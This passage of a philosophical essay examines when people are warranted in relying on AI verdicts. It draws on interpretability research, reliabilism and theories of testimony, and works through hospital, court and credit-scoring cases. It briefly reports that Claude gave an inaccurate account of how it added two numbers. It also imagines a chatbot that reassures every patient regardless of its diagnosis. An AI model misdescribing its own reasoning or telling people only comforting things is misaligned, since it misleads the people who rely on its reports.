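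In one experiment, Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and had it suggest one other symptom to ask about. Its top answer was "visual disturbances", a sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The symptoms had activated an internal feature for preeclampsia, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the top answer changed to "decreased appetite", which fits a rival diagnosis. This is evidence that the model had learned more than which words often occur together.

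This is much better evidence than a fluent explanation. When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. In fact, it had combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit.

Sound circuitry doesn't have to use human concepts, though. To find the month eight months after June, the model Llama-3.1-8B converts June to 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. People might follow the same steps, but the model adds the numbers by representing them as positions on several circles at once, which is not how schoolchildren add. If this counts as understanding, an AI can understand something without sharing our grounds. Reliabilists could also accept most of the theory, since it partly defines sound circuitry by its reliability. They would say that the theory explains what makes some models reliable,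 and that looking inside a model is one of several ways to find out whether it is reliable.

### Must the user grasp the AI's concepts?

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) argues that users can't understand an AI's decision without some grasp of the model that made it. He gives the example of someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the planet but has never thought about how. This person knows why the earth is warming but doesn't understand it, because he couldn't say what would happen if all human activity stopped or a huge volcano erupted. A doctor who knows only which inputs tend to produce which verdicts is in a similar position. Páez thinks that settling for this kind of knowledge means treating the model as a "reliable oracle".

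His main objection to oracles is that patterns in past data may not continue, so a good record can't by itself give the doctor confidence about new cases. He also thinks that when a decision causes harm, nobody can settle who is to blame by looking at the model's past accuracy. His remedy is to give users a simpler model that approximates the original. He thinks this model can be useful for the same reason as an underground map, which gets the distances between stations wrong but the lines and intersections right.

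Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also wants users to understand the models they rely on, but she thinks simpler approximations are the wrong way to help them. A doctor who can't follow the original model can't tell where the simpler one departs from it. One of Rudin's examples is a pair of nearly identical heat maps for a single picture of a dog. One showed the parts of the picture that a classifier used as evidence for a Siberian husky, and the other showed the parts it used as evidence for a transverse flute. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends building models that people can understand from the start.

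This policy would have a serious drawback if readable models were much less accurate. Rudin argues that they often aren't, at least when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or number of past crimes. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. For images, she claims only that some forms of interpretability don't reduce accuracy. If a readable model is just as accurate, reliabilists have no reason to prefer the opaque one. The main disagreement is over cases like the hospital's, where the opaque model may detect tumours that no readable model can.

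Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that we should trust a model only if we are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and that reliability isn't enough for this. He discusses a model for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its positive and negative training images came from different collections, which happened to differ in the amount of space above patients' shoulders, and the model learned to use that difference. Vandenburgh thinks that even if the model were reliable, a doctor who believed its verdict wouldn't know that her patient had COVID-19, because the verdict would depend partly on how the patient was positioned. He compares the doctor to a court that holds a company liable for a bus crash merely because it runs 80% of the city's buses.

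Reliabilists reply, as Vandenburgh acknowledges, that a strange feature matters only if it makes the model less reliable. The space above a patient's shoulders probably would, since another hospital might position its patients differently. But if COVID-19 made people everywhere hold their shoulders slightly lower, that space would be a symptom, and doctors could learn a lot from it. The problem is therefore the feature's loose connection to the disease, not its absence from textbooks. Vandenburgh also asks only that the model use the right features, without requiring every doctor to understand them.

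In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) accept that a reliable model can justify a belief even when nobody can explain how it works, but they argue that reliability does not provide moral justification. If a risk score leads a judge to lengthen someone's sentence, that person should be able to contest it, and somebody should have to answer for it. They recommend using models within human procedures that make this possible. These are obligations to the people affected, like a lender's duty to give reasons, and a court could meet them without any judge sharing the model's concepts.

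### Noticing that a verdict has gone wrong

The example of the coffee cup suggests a more direct argument that warrant requires shared concepts:

1. Even reliable systems make mistakes, and nobody is warranted in relying on a verdict while ignoring signs that it is mistaken.
2. So reliance has warrant only if the AI or its user could notice such signs.
3. Noticing them requires knowing what else should be true if the verdict is correct, and what could have produced it if it isn't.
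4. Only someone who shares the concepts behind the verdict knows this.
5. So reliance has warrant only if the AI and its user share those concepts.

Rudin gives a good example of mistakes that understanding a model could reveal. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again, requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error (about 73% if the errors are independent). Rudin describes an equally accurate model with three readable rules about age and past crimes. A judge who knew these rules and saw a 45-year-old with a teenager's score would suspect that someone had mistyped his age.

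Reliabilists can object that the second premise doesn't follow from the first, because having no signs of a mistake is different from ignoring them. Goldman's Jones isn't justified in trusting his childhood memories because he has been told that they are false, but most people have no such evidence and can trust theirs. Someone with a good watch may be warranted in believing that it is noon, even though she wouldn't notice if the watch were five minutes slow. The 300 errors that the hospital's test counted in 10,000 cases include those that nobody would have noticed, so the doctor has already allowed for such errors if she treats the model as 97% reliable.

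It is also doubtful that only someone who shares the concepts can notice the signs. A doctor can notice that the scan has another patient's name on it, or that the biopsy found no cancer. The hospital can use a second program to flag scans unlike those in the test, and investigate if the model suddenly finds twice as many cancers as it did last month. Smart and colleagues recommend regular checks that a model still fits the population it serves, and these, like the other checks, don't require anyone to know the model's grounds.

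Understanding can also do harm, because people who look for mistakes will sometimes reject correct verdicts. Suppose the doctor learns the model's concepts and begins to overrule verdicts that look wrong to her. Over another 10,000 cases like those in the test, she corrects half of the 300 mistakes but also overrules 2% of the 9,700 correct verdicts, which is 194 of them. She has removed 150 errors and added 194, so accuracy falls from 97% to about 96.6%. At that rate of correction, she would improve accuracy only if she overruled fewer than about 1.5% of the correct verdicts. Experiments can test whether real doctors manage this, including those that give clinicians explanations along with AI advice.

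The argument is stronger for mistakes that nobody has thought to test for. A monitoring program detects the kinds of problems its makers expected, whereas a person who understands the model can notice a new one. Hospitals therefore have a good reason to employ someone who understands their models as well as anyone can. But that person could be an engineer rather than the doctor, and it doesn't follow that the doctor lacks warrant for relying on the model when nothing has gone wrong.

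### Combining the verdict with other evidence

Doctors rarely have only an AI's verdict to go on. They also examine patients, read their notes and talk to them, which leads to another argument:

1. A doctor's confidence in a diagnosis should reflect all her evidence, including the AI's verdict and her own findings.
2. How much a finding should add to the verdict depends on whether the AI has already taken it into account.
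3. She can tell whether it has only if she knows the AI's grounds.
4. So she must know the AI's grounds before her confidence has warrant.

Rudin makes a related point about courts. COMPAS scores don't account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to combine the score with the seriousness themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this. A judge who assumes the score already reflects a particularly brutal crime will give the crime too little weight. It is also very difficult to work out how to adjust a score from an opaque model.

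Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients like this one have a certain cancer, so the probability before any tests is 10%. An AI flags 90 of the 100 patients who have it and 90 of the 900 who don't. A positive result is therefore nine times as common among patients with the cancer (90%) as among those without it (10%), a figure statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Half of the 180 flagged patients have the cancer, so a positive result raises the probability to 50%.

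The doctor has also found that her patient is losing weight. Suppose that 60% of patients with this cancer lose weight and 20% of the others do, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. If weight loss is independent of the AI's result within each group, 54 of the 90 flagged patients with cancer have lost weight, and so have 18 of the 90 flagged patients without it. So 54 of these 72 patients, or 75%, have cancer. It is quicker to use odds, which start at 1 to 9 and become 3 to 1 when multiplied by 9 for the AI's result and by 3 for the weight loss.

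Now suppose the AI had the patient's weight records, and its result already reflects everything the weight loss could reveal about cancer. Multiplying the odds by 3 would then count the same evidence twice, and the right answer is still 50%. A doctor who would recommend surgery at 75% but not at 50% has to know whether the AI's result already accounts for the weight loss.

Reliabilists can accept all of this and still deny that she needs to know the AI's grounds. She needs to know how often patients with both a positive result and weight loss turn out to have cancer. The hospital can find out by counting how many past patients with both had it. If about 75% did, she should add the weight loss to the AI's result, and if about 50% did, she should ignore the weight loss. A rule for combining verdicts with other evidence is itself a process that leads to beliefs, and people can test its reliability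 the same way they test the AI's.

Even knowing the AI's grounds might not be enough. Suppose the AI never received the patient's weight but relied partly on signs of muscle wasting in the scan, which often accompany weight loss. A list of its grounds wouldn't mention weight. If the doctor concluded that her finding was independent and multiplied by 3, she would be too confident, and the hospital could see this from its count of past patients.

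But counting works less well when there are many findings to consider. Ten yes-or-no findings can occur in 1,024 combinations, and 20 in more than a million, so the hospital will have seen few or no patients with most combinations. Statisticians can assume that findings combine in some simple way and test whether that assumption works overall, but it may still fail for an unusual patient.

Some evidence isn't in any database, either. Suppose the patient tells the doctor that he had pneumonia last month, which can leave marks on a lung scan. If the AI was responding to those marks, its verdict is now worth much less, but if it was responding to something else, the verdict may be nearly as good as before. A judge could learn from a list of COMPAS's inputs that it ignores the seriousness of the crime. A similar list wouldn't help the doctor, because the input was the whole scan and she needs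 to know what the AI found in it. This is the best case for the argument, because she would learn something important from the AI's grounds that she can't learn from its track record.

She could also repeat the scan in a few weeks, or the hospital could check the AI's record among patients who have recently had pneumonia. Smart and colleagues complained in 2020 that people can't give a model new information that might change its output. This is true of the hospital's model, which accepts only scans, but a doctor using a chatbot could tell it about the pneumonia and ask again. The AI would then combine the evidence itself, and the hospital could test how well it does so.

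If none of these is possible today, her ignorance of the grounds makes her evidence less precise. She can't justifiably assign an exact probability to cancer, such as 75%, but she may still have ample warrant for believing that the probability is high enough to justify ordering a biopsy.

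## What the philosophy of testimony says about shared content

Most of what doctors know about cancer comes from other people. They haven't run the trials themselves, and they often couldn't say what evidence convinced the researchers who did. Philosophers call this testimony, which means learning that something is true from someone else's statement that it is. If people can learn from speakers whose evidence they have never seen and whose minds differ from their own, perhaps they can learn from a machine in much the same way.

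Philosophers have long disagreed about whether listeners need evidence that a speaker is reliable. Reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, think they do. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes it, a listener is justified in believing a statement only if she has positive reasons to think it reliable, and those reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, think people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless something counts against it.

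Three-year-olds are a problem for reductionists, because they seem to learn a great deal from their parents without having lived long enough to check their parents' record. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey raises a problem for non-reductionists. She imagines aliens who drop a notebook in what looks like English, apparently reporting that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. A reader has no particular reason to doubt the report but would be rash to believe it. An untested chatbot seems closer to the notebook than to a parent. Reid thought that human beings are naturally disposed to tell the truth, but nobody should assume the same of a new program.

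The hospital's doctor has read a report of the results from the 10,000 cases, so she seems to satisfy even the reductionists. But she didn't run the tests herself, so her reasons for relying on the machine rest on human testimony. A strict reductionist would also want to know why she believes the testers.

### Must the listener grasp exactly what the speaker asserted?

Sanford Goldberg gives the most demanding answer to this question. Adler's *Anti-Individualism*, a review of Goldberg's 2007 book of the same name, lists Goldberg's three conditions for knowledge from testimony. The speaker must be reliable, the listener must be reliable at working out what the speaker claimed, and the listener must be able to tell reliable speakers from unreliable ones. Under Goldberg's Same Content condition, the listener must also end up believing exactly what the speaker asserted.

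Goldberg first argues that someone who learns from testimony relies on the speaker to have represented the world correctly. Suppose a pathologist describes a growth as "suspicious", which in her laboratory means that it has at least an even chance of being cancer. A surgeon takes her to mean that it is almost certainly cancer. He isn't relying on her in the way Goldberg describes, because he hasn't understood how she represented the world. At best he is relying on the chance that something close to her claim is also true.

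Goldberg's other argument is about passing the buck. A listener who is asked how he knows what he has just learned can usually refer the question to the speaker, who has further support for the claim, and he can blame the speaker if it turns out to be false. The surgeon can't do either, because the pathologist never claimed that the growth was almost certainly cancer, and she may even think that it isn't.

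Goldberg thinks that public rules of language must fix what each sentence asserts, because strangers know little about each other's beliefs. If someone says that the president is in Galveston but means Houston, a listener who goes to Galveston can still blame him.

Adler objects that understanding is usually looser than this. One person may count older teenagers as adults and another may not. When a host says dinner starts at six, the guests may disagree about whether they can arrive five minutes late or twenty. Their understandings are close enough for most practical purposes, and it would be odd to say that none of them had learned when dinner was.

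Some philosophers have a further reason to resist Goldberg because they think a person's concepts depend on what is in that person's head. On an extreme version of this view, two doctors who differ in any of their beliefs about arthritis have different concepts of it, so they never mean exactly the same thing by "arthritis is painful". Hardly anyone would then ever learn from testimony if doing so required identical content.

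They can reply by distinguishing a content from the state of affairs it represents. "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" arguably differ in content, since someone could believe one and doubt the other. But both names refer to Venus, so the sentences represent the same state of affairs and can't differ in truth value. According to the Similar Content condition, a listener can learn from a speaker whose concepts differ from hers, as long as her belief represents the same state of affairs as the speaker's assertion and she forms that belief reliably.

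This condition answers both of Goldberg's arguments. If the two doctors' sentences about arthritis represent the same state of affairs, either doctor can rely on the other to be right and pass challenges on to her. The condition still excludes the surgeon, because an even chance of cancer and near-certainty of cancer are different states of affairs. It also explains how people with different concepts can talk about the same things. Most of them are disposed to treat "arthritis" as a word for whatever the experts are talking about, even if they know little about joints.

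Neither condition requires the listener to share the speaker's evidence. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two detectives investigate a theft from a restaurant. One has excellent evidence that Steph did it alone, and the other has excellent evidence that Seth did it alone. Each tells you only that there was exactly one thief. You seem justified in believing this, although you don't know either detective's grounds and their grounds conflict. So the demand for shared content, even in Goldberg's strict form, concerns what is claimed, and it doesn't support the further claim that a doctor must share a model's grounds.

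### Learning from a remark without knowing that anyone meant it

It may be unclear whether a machine means anything by its words. A thought experiment in Peet's *Testimonial Knowledge Without Knowledge of What is Said* suggests that people can learn from those words despite this uncertainty.

A scientist has secretly put a chip in the brain of Sally, who loves cars. Whenever she is near a fuel-efficient car, the chip randomly turns on or off. If it is on and she doesn't intend to comment on the car's efficiency, it makes her say "that is a fuel efficient car." One day she sees such a car, hesitates because her friend Matt may not care about cars, and then decides on a whim to tell him. She means what she says, but the chip was on and would have made her say it even if she had decided not to.

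Peet thinks Matt now knows that the car is fuel efficient, because he couldn't easily have been wrong about it. But Matt doesn't know that Sally intended to say so, because if she had kept quiet, the chip would have produced the same words and he would have formed the same belief about her intention. On the widely held view that saying something requires intending to say it, Matt has learned from Sally's statement without knowing that she made it. In another version, the chip has produced most of Sally's remarks about cars all afternoon, so Matt has often been wrong about her intentions while still being right about the cars.

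In a more ordinary example, two investigators are working on a series of murders. One phones the other from the latest scene and says, "The murderer is clearly insane." She might mean the murderer of this victim or the murderer they have been looking for. Her colleague assumes the second and happens to be right, but he had no way to tell which she meant. This doesn't matter, because they both know that the same person committed all the murders.

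These cases count against the further demand that the listener know he believes what the speaker asserted. They don't count against the Same Content condition itself, because in each case he does believe it. They also involve a human speaker who knows what she is talking about and means what she says, so they don't show that Matt could get testimony from the chip alone. When the chip produces the words, Sally may be only an instrument. But Matt's belief about the car would be just as secure, which is what matters to someone deciding which car to buy.

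### Bertha, Alan and sources with strange minds

*Testimonial Knowledge* (Graham, 2016) retells Lackey's best-known example, in which a brain lesion compels a woman called Bertha to lie consistently about wild animals. She says that the deer she sees are horses and that the horses are deer. Her parents take her to a surgeon, who finds that he can't safely remove the lesion and secretly creates a second one that distorts her beliefs about what she sees. Now when she sees a deer she believes it is a horse, and because she still lies, she says it was a deer.

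Nearly all of Bertha's statements about the animals around her are true, even though she has almost entirely false beliefs about them. When she tells Henry that there is a deer near the trail, he believes her. Lackey and Graham both think he comes to know it. On Graham's account, Henry knows because his belief has a safe basis, meaning that he wouldn't easily be mistaken when he relies on it.

So a source can be useful even if its inner states are systematically wrong. But Bertha's concepts are normal. She knows what deer are and uses the word "deer" as everyone else does. An AI with unfamiliar categories is more like Alan, Graham's own example, whose colour experiences, concepts and words are all inverted. The sky looks yellow to him and he believes it is yellow, but his word for yellow is "blue". When his friend Eddie phones from Chicago to ask about the weather in Malibu, where Alan lives,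 Alan reports blue skies for miles.

On Graham's reading, Alan has asserted that the sky is yellow, Eddie has misunderstood him, and Eddie now knows that the sky is blue. This violates both the Similar Content condition and the stricter one, because a blue sky and a yellow sky are different states of affairs. Some people will say instead that Alan's word "blue" means blue whatever he has in mind, because his community uses it that way. They can cite Burge's case of the man who says he has "arthritis" in his thigh. Alan would then be like Bertha, whose statements are true but whose beliefs are false.

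Goldberg denies that anyone can get testimonial knowledge of something the speaker never asserted. Graham answers that Eddie listens and believes exactly as he would with any other friend, so it would be artificial to put his knowledge in a separate category. This dispute matters little for the question of warrant, because if Eddie plans a trip to Malibu based on what Alan tells him, he is relying on a very good source whether or not his knowledge counts as testimonial.

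The arrangement is fragile, though. If one of Bertha's lesions healed while the other remained, her reports would become false. Similarly, suppose one programmer accidentally swapped the hospital model's two labels and another accidentally swapped them back on the screen. The verdicts would be accurate until somebody fixed one of the mistakes. Henry and the doctor can both be warranted in relying on a source like this, but people who understood how it worked would know not to fix one fault without the other.

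Henry's position would also change if he learned only half of the truth, that Bertha has a compulsion to lie about animals. He ought then to stop believing her until he found out about the other lesion or checked some of her reports. Unfamiliar categories, unlike compulsive lying, are not a reason to expect false statements, at least once the model has been right about 9,700 patients. So a doctor who learns that the model's categories match no medical term is not in the same position as Henry, though she might think she is.

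### Can a source give knowledge that it doesn't have?

Many philosophers think that Bertha can't give Henry testimonial knowledge, because she lacks that knowledge herself. They accept what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Transmission View, that a listener can know something from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it too. Its defenders compare testimony with memory, because a person can't know something today just by remembering it if they never knew it before.

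A similar principle about reasoning, called counter-closure, holds that someone who comes to know a conclusion by inferring it from a premise must know the premise. If the hospital's model knows nothing, as seems likely for a program that only sorts scans, it may appear that nobody can gain knowledge from its verdicts.

The Transmission View has well-known counterexamples. Lackey describes a creationist teacher who has studied the textbooks and teaches her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it, but her pupils seem to learn it from her. Speakers can also know something and fail to pass that knowledge on. In a case that Graham adapts from Robert Nozick, a father visits his sick mother in hospital and truthfully tells her that her grandson is well. He would have told her the same if the boy had been ill, to avoid upsetting her. A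 chatbot that had worked out the correct diagnosis but reassured every patient would be a poor source for the same reason.

Defenders of the Transmission View can reply that if the teacher's pupils do know, their knowledge isn't testimonial. The pupils would be treating her statement as a sign, like a footprint, and relying on background knowledge of how such statements correlate with the facts. Graham doubts that this describes schoolchildren fairly, since they respond to her just as they would to a teacher who believed the lesson.

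It does, however, describe the hospital's doctor very well. She infers that her patient has cancer from the model's verdict and its record. Her premises are about what the screen shows and what the record is, and she can know both. Counter-closure requires her to know these premises, but doesn't require the model to know anything. If the Transmission View is true, she can't correctly call her knowledge testimonial, but her reasoning is unaffected.

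### Instruments and talking machines

If the model isn't a speaker, the obvious alternative is that it is an instrument. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman 2023) reviews several accounts of how people learn from instruments. Keith Lehrer thinks users must accept that an instrument is trustworthy and be able to defend this against objections. Ernest Sosa thinks they need a rational basis for accepting its output, which they build up by using it and finding that it gives the right answer. Alan Millar starts from the ability to recognise what a sign indicates, as when a driver sees from the gauge that the tank is half full. Goldberg, too, separates beliefs based on an instrument's read-out from beliefs based on testimony, partly because only a speaker is open to full criticism for getting something wrong.

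Freiman thinks these accounts suit fuel gauges much better than chatbots, because they concern signs and the reliability of devices, whereas a chatbot produces sentences whose content people may want to assess. This difference also affects testing. The hospital's model has only two outputs, and testers can count how often each is right. But a chatbot may give a patient a sentence it has never produced before. That sentence has no track record, so testers have to group it with others on the same subject, which requires reading it.

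Freiman doesn't want to call such sentences testimony either. Most theorists assume that a testifier intends to tell people something, is answerable for it, and is a fitting object of trust, and he thinks machines meet none of these conditions. Elizabeth Fricker similarly regards recorded announcements at railway stations as fake testimony. Freiman therefore proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for beliefs that people get from sentences with a non-human source. Christopher Green, by contrast, argues that machines can testify, because a belief from a machine can have the same content and standing as one from a person, and the listener forms it with the same abilities.

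The new category of technology-based belief may help sort beliefs, but it doesn't explain what warrants them. Someone who believes a chatbot's advice about aspirin has a technology-based belief whether the chatbot is excellent or terrible.

### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that treating machines as speakers is a serious mistake. They start from the common view that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do, and add the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that asserting something makes the speaker responsible for defending it. Someone who claims that a coin is pure copper, for example, is committed to its conducting electricity and to its not being aluminium. If machines can't take on responsibilities, they can't assert anything. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that machines' outputs give people no reason to believe anything unless a human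 vouches for them.

Brandom gives the example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. Even if the parrot is always right, it hasn't described anything, because it has no idea that red things are coloured or that they aren't green. Sparrow and Flenady think that AI outputs are like the squawks and "lack conceptual content altogether". They accept that ChatGPT can sometimes report that red things are coloured, but they write that it can't stop when a light turns red or be held responsible for failing to. The point about stopping is weak, since driverless cars, which they mention themselves, stop at red lights every day. Their argument therefore depends mainly on responsibility.

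The parrot example also proves less than it seems to. Brandom allows that people can infer from the parrot's squawk that something red is nearby, as they can from a photocell. A woman living alone on an island who had checked the squawks for a year would be like Norman with his 10,000 checked hunches. She would have an excellent reason to believe the next squawk, though nobody had vouched for the bird. Sparrow and Flenady would rightly say that she is responsible for the conclusion she draws, but so is everyone who reads a thermometer.

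Another of Lackey's cases helps separate responsibility from evidence. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and a stranger, Evelyn, overhears. Your friend has given an assurance only to you. But if you and Evelyn know equally much about your friend, it is hard to see why your belief would be better supported than hers. The assurance gives you someone to complain to if the shop is shut, which is worth having, but it doesn't make the shop more likely to be open.

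Sparrow and Flenady's conditions for vouching are mild in practice. The person who vouches for a machine needn't always be able to explain how it works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgment has watched it over time and found it reliable. The community that uses the machine must also be able to assess what people infer from its outputs, and it can always withdraw its approval. This is why they think the testimony gap can be "plastered over" but never closed. The gap does the most harm when institutions hold someone responsible for outputs she couldn't check, as a hospital might do to a junior doctor.

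Other philosophers would rather change the idea of responsibility. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that responsibility for what a chatbot says seems to belong to the chatbot itself. So either chatbots don't really speak, or we need a broader notion of responsibility that covers them.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people already treat chatbots' outputs as testimony, since they believe chatbots on many subjects and adjust their confidence to the topic and the chatbot's record. It concludes that nobody should dismiss a chatbot's statements on one subject, such as its own inner states, without a principled reason. This demand for consistency seems fair, but people also adjust their confidence in thermometers, so the habit doesn't show that people regard chatbots as speakers. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) more modestly suggests that we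 treat AIs as if they were human testifiers, without believing that they are, the way scientists use models. This keeps the useful comparisons with human experts, though each one needs checking before anyone relies on it.

### Burge on messages from computers

Tyler Burge once came close to giving machines the same standing as speakers. His Acceptance Principle holds, roughly, that people are warranted in relying on the word of others unless they have reason not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* gives the argument in three steps:

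1. Speech and writing are signs of thoughts that have a definite content.
2. Such thoughts are a sign of a rational source.
3. Rational sources can be relied on to present the truth.

The listener doesn't have to go through this argument. She has what Burge calls an entitlement, a warrant that people can have without understanding it. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) identifies two entitlements in his account, one to rely on her own understanding of the message and another to rely on the rationality of its source.

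In 1998 Burge applied the idea to the four-colour theorem, according to which any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it with a computer that checked far more cases than they could. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), Burge regarded the computer as a resource for reasoning because it was simply carrying out Appel and Haken's reasoning. He held that they were entitled to accept its intelligible print-outs without first gathering evidence that it was reliable or working properly, although evidence of a fault would have removed the entitlement.

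Burge originally thought warrant from testimony could be purely a priori, meaning independent of experience. By 2013 he had decided this was a big mistake, because a listener has to perceive the words, which makes her warrant at least slightly empirical. He still thinks her most basic warrant doesn't depend on an inference about the speaker's reliability.

It is doubtful that a chatbot's message gives its users this entitlement. The argument moves from intelligible words to a rational source, but a chatbot can write intelligibly because it has learned from text that people wrote. Those people were rational sources, but perhaps none of them presented this particular sentence as true. Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that chatbots pose a new problem, which the ways people decide whether to believe more familiar sources do not solve. Even if a user started with a default entitlement,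 knowing that chatbots sometimes write fluent falsehoods would give her a reason for doubt that undermines it. She would then need evidence about the chatbot's record, which reductionists hold she needed from the beginning.

Burge's account is even more clearly limited when applied to opaque systems. He considers a mathematical genius whose reasoning other people can't follow. In his view, those people lack the kind of warrant that Appel and Haken had, but they can have an inductive warrant for believing the genius if his track record is strong enough. The hospital's model is in the same position as the genius. So shared grounds matter for Burge because they allow people to rely on a machine without first checking its record.

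### What each model requires

| Way of understanding the reliance | What has to match | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony, Same Content | The user must believe exactly what the source asserted | The evidence each of them has |
| Testimony, Similar Content | Both contents must represent the same state of affairs | Their concepts and their evidence |
| Testimony on a safe basis (Graham) | What the user takes the source to claim must reliably be true | What the source believes or means |
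| Transmission of knowledge | The source must know the very thing that the user learns | The user's grasp of how the source knows it |
| Human vouching (Sparrow and Flenady) | The people involved must be able to assess what follows from the output | The machine's internal categories |
| Technology-based belief (Freiman) | The sentence must have the content that the user comes to believe | Whether anything behind it has intentions |
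| Instrument | The user's reading must fit what the output reliably indicates | Everything inside the device |
| Burge's entitlement | The message must be intelligible and the reasoning transparent to people | Whether the user has checked the record |

Burge's account is the only one here that requires a match in the grounds, and anyone who can't meet that requirement can rely on a track record instead. Accounts that require the source to assert or know something would exclude the hospital's model as a source of testimony, but the doctor could still use it as an instrument. She would then need a match in the target, meaning that what she takes the label to report is what it reliably indicates. The biopsies and follow-up in the hospital's test supplied that match.

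## Whether the output means what its users take it to mean

A track record is a record of being right about something in particular. The hospital's 9,700 correct verdicts support the doctor's belief that her patient has cancer only because the testers checked them against cancer itself, not against a radiologist's notes. So even reliabilists have a reason to require that the verdict be about what the doctor takes it to be about, however little she needs to know about the grounds for it.

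### Lucie's credit score

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank that refuses a woman called Lucie a mortgage because an AI system called SmartCredit has given her a very poor credit score of 550. She asks what the number means, and the bank replies that it represents how creditworthy she is. She then asks what makes it mean that. When she asks which facts about her led to the score, the bank can only show her an enormous series of calculations.

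Lucie's last question is about the grounds, and reliabilists think the bank can rely on the score without answering it. They can't say the same about her first question, because the bank can't find out whether SmartCredit is usually right until it knows what a score of 550 is supposed to mean.

Cappelen and Dever (2024) point out in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that a system can print "Lucie is high risk" without its output meaning that Lucie is high risk. The words could mean something else. Philosophers have suggested that human words get their meanings from speakers' intentions, from conventions or from causal connections with the world, but an AI system may have no intentions and take part in no conventions. If something else gives the output its meaning, we need an explanation of how it could do that. Someone who claims that the position of the quartz crystals in his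 pet rock makes the rock say that it's snowing hasn't explained how crystals could enable a rock to say anything.

Cappelen and Dever favour externalism, the view that facts outside a system help to determine what its outputs mean. SmartCredit's history is one such fact. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases in which a human assessor had scored an applicant, and adjusted it until its scores came close to the assessors'. Perhaps its scores are about creditworthiness because the assessors' scores were.

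Even if this is right and 550 does mean that Lucie is a poor risk, the bank still needs a reason to believe that she is one. A broken fuel gauge can read "full", and mean that the tank is full, when the tank is empty. SmartCredit's low error rate in training is evidence that it predicts what an assessor would have said about Lucie. That rate is evidence about whether she would repay the loan only if the assessors were good at judging that.

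### Alien content

The bank wants SmartCredit to answer a question people already ask, but other systems might draw distinctions nobody has drawn before. In one of Cappelen and Dever's examples, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers feed medical, weather, crime and traffic records into a data-mining system, which identifies a crucial factor and points to some places where it occurs: certain hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be a disease with no name yet. But it might also cut across categories like "disease" and "violence", so that people would struggle to work out what they were looking for. The output would then have alien content, meaning content that matches no human concept.

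Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to deal with this. One is bridging, which means finding human content that corresponds to the alien content. The nearest human category might be similar enough, or the two might overlap, as a description of a painting captures part of what the painting shows. Bridging can also connect very different kinds of content. Even if "ouch" only expresses pain and doesn't state anything, a listener can treat it as a report that the speaker is in pain.

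Bridging an output to a human concept can help people understand it, but they can't assume that its track record still applies. Suppose a system flags 1,000 people, and 900 of them fall ill within a year. Doctors decide that the closest human category is exhaustion, although only 600 of the 1,000 are exhausted. A doctor who takes the flag to mean "exhausted" will be right about 60% of the flagged people, while one who takes it to mean "will fall ill within a year" will be right about 90%.

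The other remedy is integration, in which people acquire the alien content themselves. They might introduce the word "gloobish" for whatever a system detects when its red light flashes. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways to do this. With semantic deference, the system is part of what the word means, so "gloobish" means having whatever feature the system picks out when the light flashes. With metasemantic deference, the system only determines which feature the word stands for, and from then on "gloobish" means having that feature.

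Semantic and metasemantic deference would have different implications if an update made the light respond to a different feature. Under semantic deference, the meaning of "gloobish" would change too, so the updated system would not be getting gloobishness wrong, whereas under metasemantic deference the word would keep its old meaning and the system would now be making mistakes.

Cappelen and Dever want metasemantic deference because the other kind gives people only "thin arms-length access" to the content. But they aren't sure we can achieve it. Deferring to someone may involve respecting them and thinking they know more than we do, and it may not make sense to respect an AI system, which may not know anything. People could instead try to learn the category from examples, although the examples may not settle what they have in common.

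Their complaint about semantic deference is fair if the aim is to communicate with the system. Someone who only wants to rely on it may need much less. Suppose a drug cures 900 of 1,000 patients for whom the light flashes and 300 of 1,000 for whom it doesn't. A doctor could prescribe the drug when she sees the flash, without knowing what gloobish patients have in common. She believes that this patient will probably recover if he takes the drug. She understands that belief, and the record is direct evidence for it. She would need to know more about gloobishness if she wanted to prevent it.

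### Accurate about the label, wrong about the target

A much more ordinary reason users can misinterpret an output is that the developers used a proxy label. SmartCredit's label is an assessor's score, but the bank wants to predict whether the applicant would repay.

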